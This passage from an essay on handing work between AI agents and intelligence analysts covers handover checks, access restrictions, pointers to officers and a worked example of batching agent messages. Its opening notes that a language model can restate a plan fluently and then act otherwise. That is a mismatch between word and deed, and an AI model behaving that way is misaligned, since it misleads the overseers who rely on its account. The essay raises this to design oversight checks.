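The receiver's synthesis is the hardest part of I-PASS to transfer. A doctor who repeats the plan incorrectly reveals a misunderstanding, but a language model can repeat almost any plan fluently and then do something else. When an agent takes over, checking its first few actions is safer. When an analyst takes over, they could write one sentence on what they will do next, and the previous owner could correct it. The previous owner should remain responsible until the new one accepts, so that the task always has an owner.

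At two and a half minutes each, handing over the work of eight agents would take 20 minutes. That is reasonable at the end of a shift but not every time one agent passes a translation to another. A shorter note with the question, the source and the owner could be enough for those transfers.

### What an agent may not pass on

These formats don't account for limits on what the sender may tell the receiver, which are common in intelligence work. Agencies restrict reports to people with the right clearance and a need for the information, and an agent that serves several analysts may have read material that some of them aren't allowed to see.

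Suppose a monitoring agent learns from a restricted report that the only source who visited the building has been lying. The missile analyst, who lacks access to the report, is about to rely on that source. Sending the report would break the rules, but if the agent sends nothing, the analyst will issue a wrong judgement. Even a message saying only "don't use this source" may reveal that someone is in a position to know the source is lying.

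The protocols deal with restricted access only at a technical level. A2A's "authentication required" state signals that a task needs a login, which doesn't help someone who isn't entitled to one. MCP forbids servers to ask for passwords and similar secrets in an ordinary form. They have to send the person a link to a separate page, so that the secret never passes through the software in between. An agency could adapt this by sending a pointer instead of the content: "Before you publish, speak to the officer responsible for this source." The officer has access to both sides and can decide how much to say.

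Pointers have two drawbacks. Agents also interrupt the officer, who needs the same protection from interruption as the analyst. Frequent pointers would also let someone map where the restricted reports are. For the most sensitive material, the agent might have to alert only the officer, who then decides whether to contact the analyst. Because the agent would send the analyst no message, the officer's alert has to include who is at risk of making the mistake and when they will publish.

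Access rules also limit the intermediary, which must be able to read two messages to detect that they describe the same event. Giving it access to everything means a single error or break-in could expose material from every restricted programme. But with less access it can't merge duplicates across programmes, and an analyst may mistake one source cited in two restricted reports for two separate sources. A separate intermediary for each level of access, with a person to connect them, seems safer.

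An agent with a faulty access profile, like the FBI analyst's in 2009, could search thoroughly and find nothing. It should report "no access to two of five databases" instead of "no results", if the rules allow it to disclose that those databases exist.

### A morning with eight agents

A hypothetical morning shows how these rules work together. The missile analyst has eight agents and is drafting an assessment of the building from 8:00 to 12:00. The agents send 32 messages, one every seven and a half minutes:

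| Message | Number | Under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that matches one of the analyst's rules | 1 | Interrupts at once |
| Ordinary finding | 13 | Waits for a batch |
| Finding that repeats another | 6 | Merged with the original |
| Routine finding | 4 | Held by the intermediary |
| Request with a close deadline | 1 | Interrupts before the deadline |
| Request that can wait | 4 | Waits for a batch |
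| Request that repeats another | 1 | Merged with the original |
| Request for a harmless search | 2 | Approved in advance by type |

This example assumes that a finding takes one minute to read and a request takes five minutes to decide, since these requests are simpler than the ten-minute ones in the earlier example. After each interruption, the analyst needs two minutes to get back into the draft. Batches arrive at breakpoints near 9:15, 10:30 and 11:45, and the analyst needs one minute to recover from each. At noon, the analyst spends ten minutes checking a sample of the items held back or approved under the rules.

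| | Immediate delivery | Under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions in the middle of work | 32 | 2 |
| Pauses for a batch | 0 | 3 |
| Reading findings | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Deciding requests | 40 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Getting back into the draft | 64 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Checking the rules | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 128 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Left for the draft | 112 minutes | 184 minutes |

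With immediate delivery, the analyst never gets more than four and a half minutes of uninterrupted work on the draft. Under the rules, uninterrupted stretches average about half an hour. The warning arrives equally fast either way, but with immediate delivery it is one of 32 similar-looking alerts.

Of the 72 minutes saved, 57 come from the assumed two minutes of recovery. If the analyst needs only ten seconds to recover, which is closer to what laboratory studies measured, the rules save about 20 minutes. Most of that comes from merging duplicates and approving harmless searches in advance, neither of which depends on a theory of attention. The table leaves out the hours spent writing and updating the rules.

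The rules slow the agents down. A request held for the next batch waits about 37 minutes on average, so the four held requests take up two and a half hours of agent time. That is acceptable if the agents have other work to do, but not if one of the agents was following a ship that left port during the wait.

The other drawback of holding findings is that the analyst may miss one, which the count of minutes doesn't include. Suppose one of the four held findings was the delivery of cable. If the analyst has time at noon to check only one, chosen at random, the chance of picking the cable delivery is one in four.
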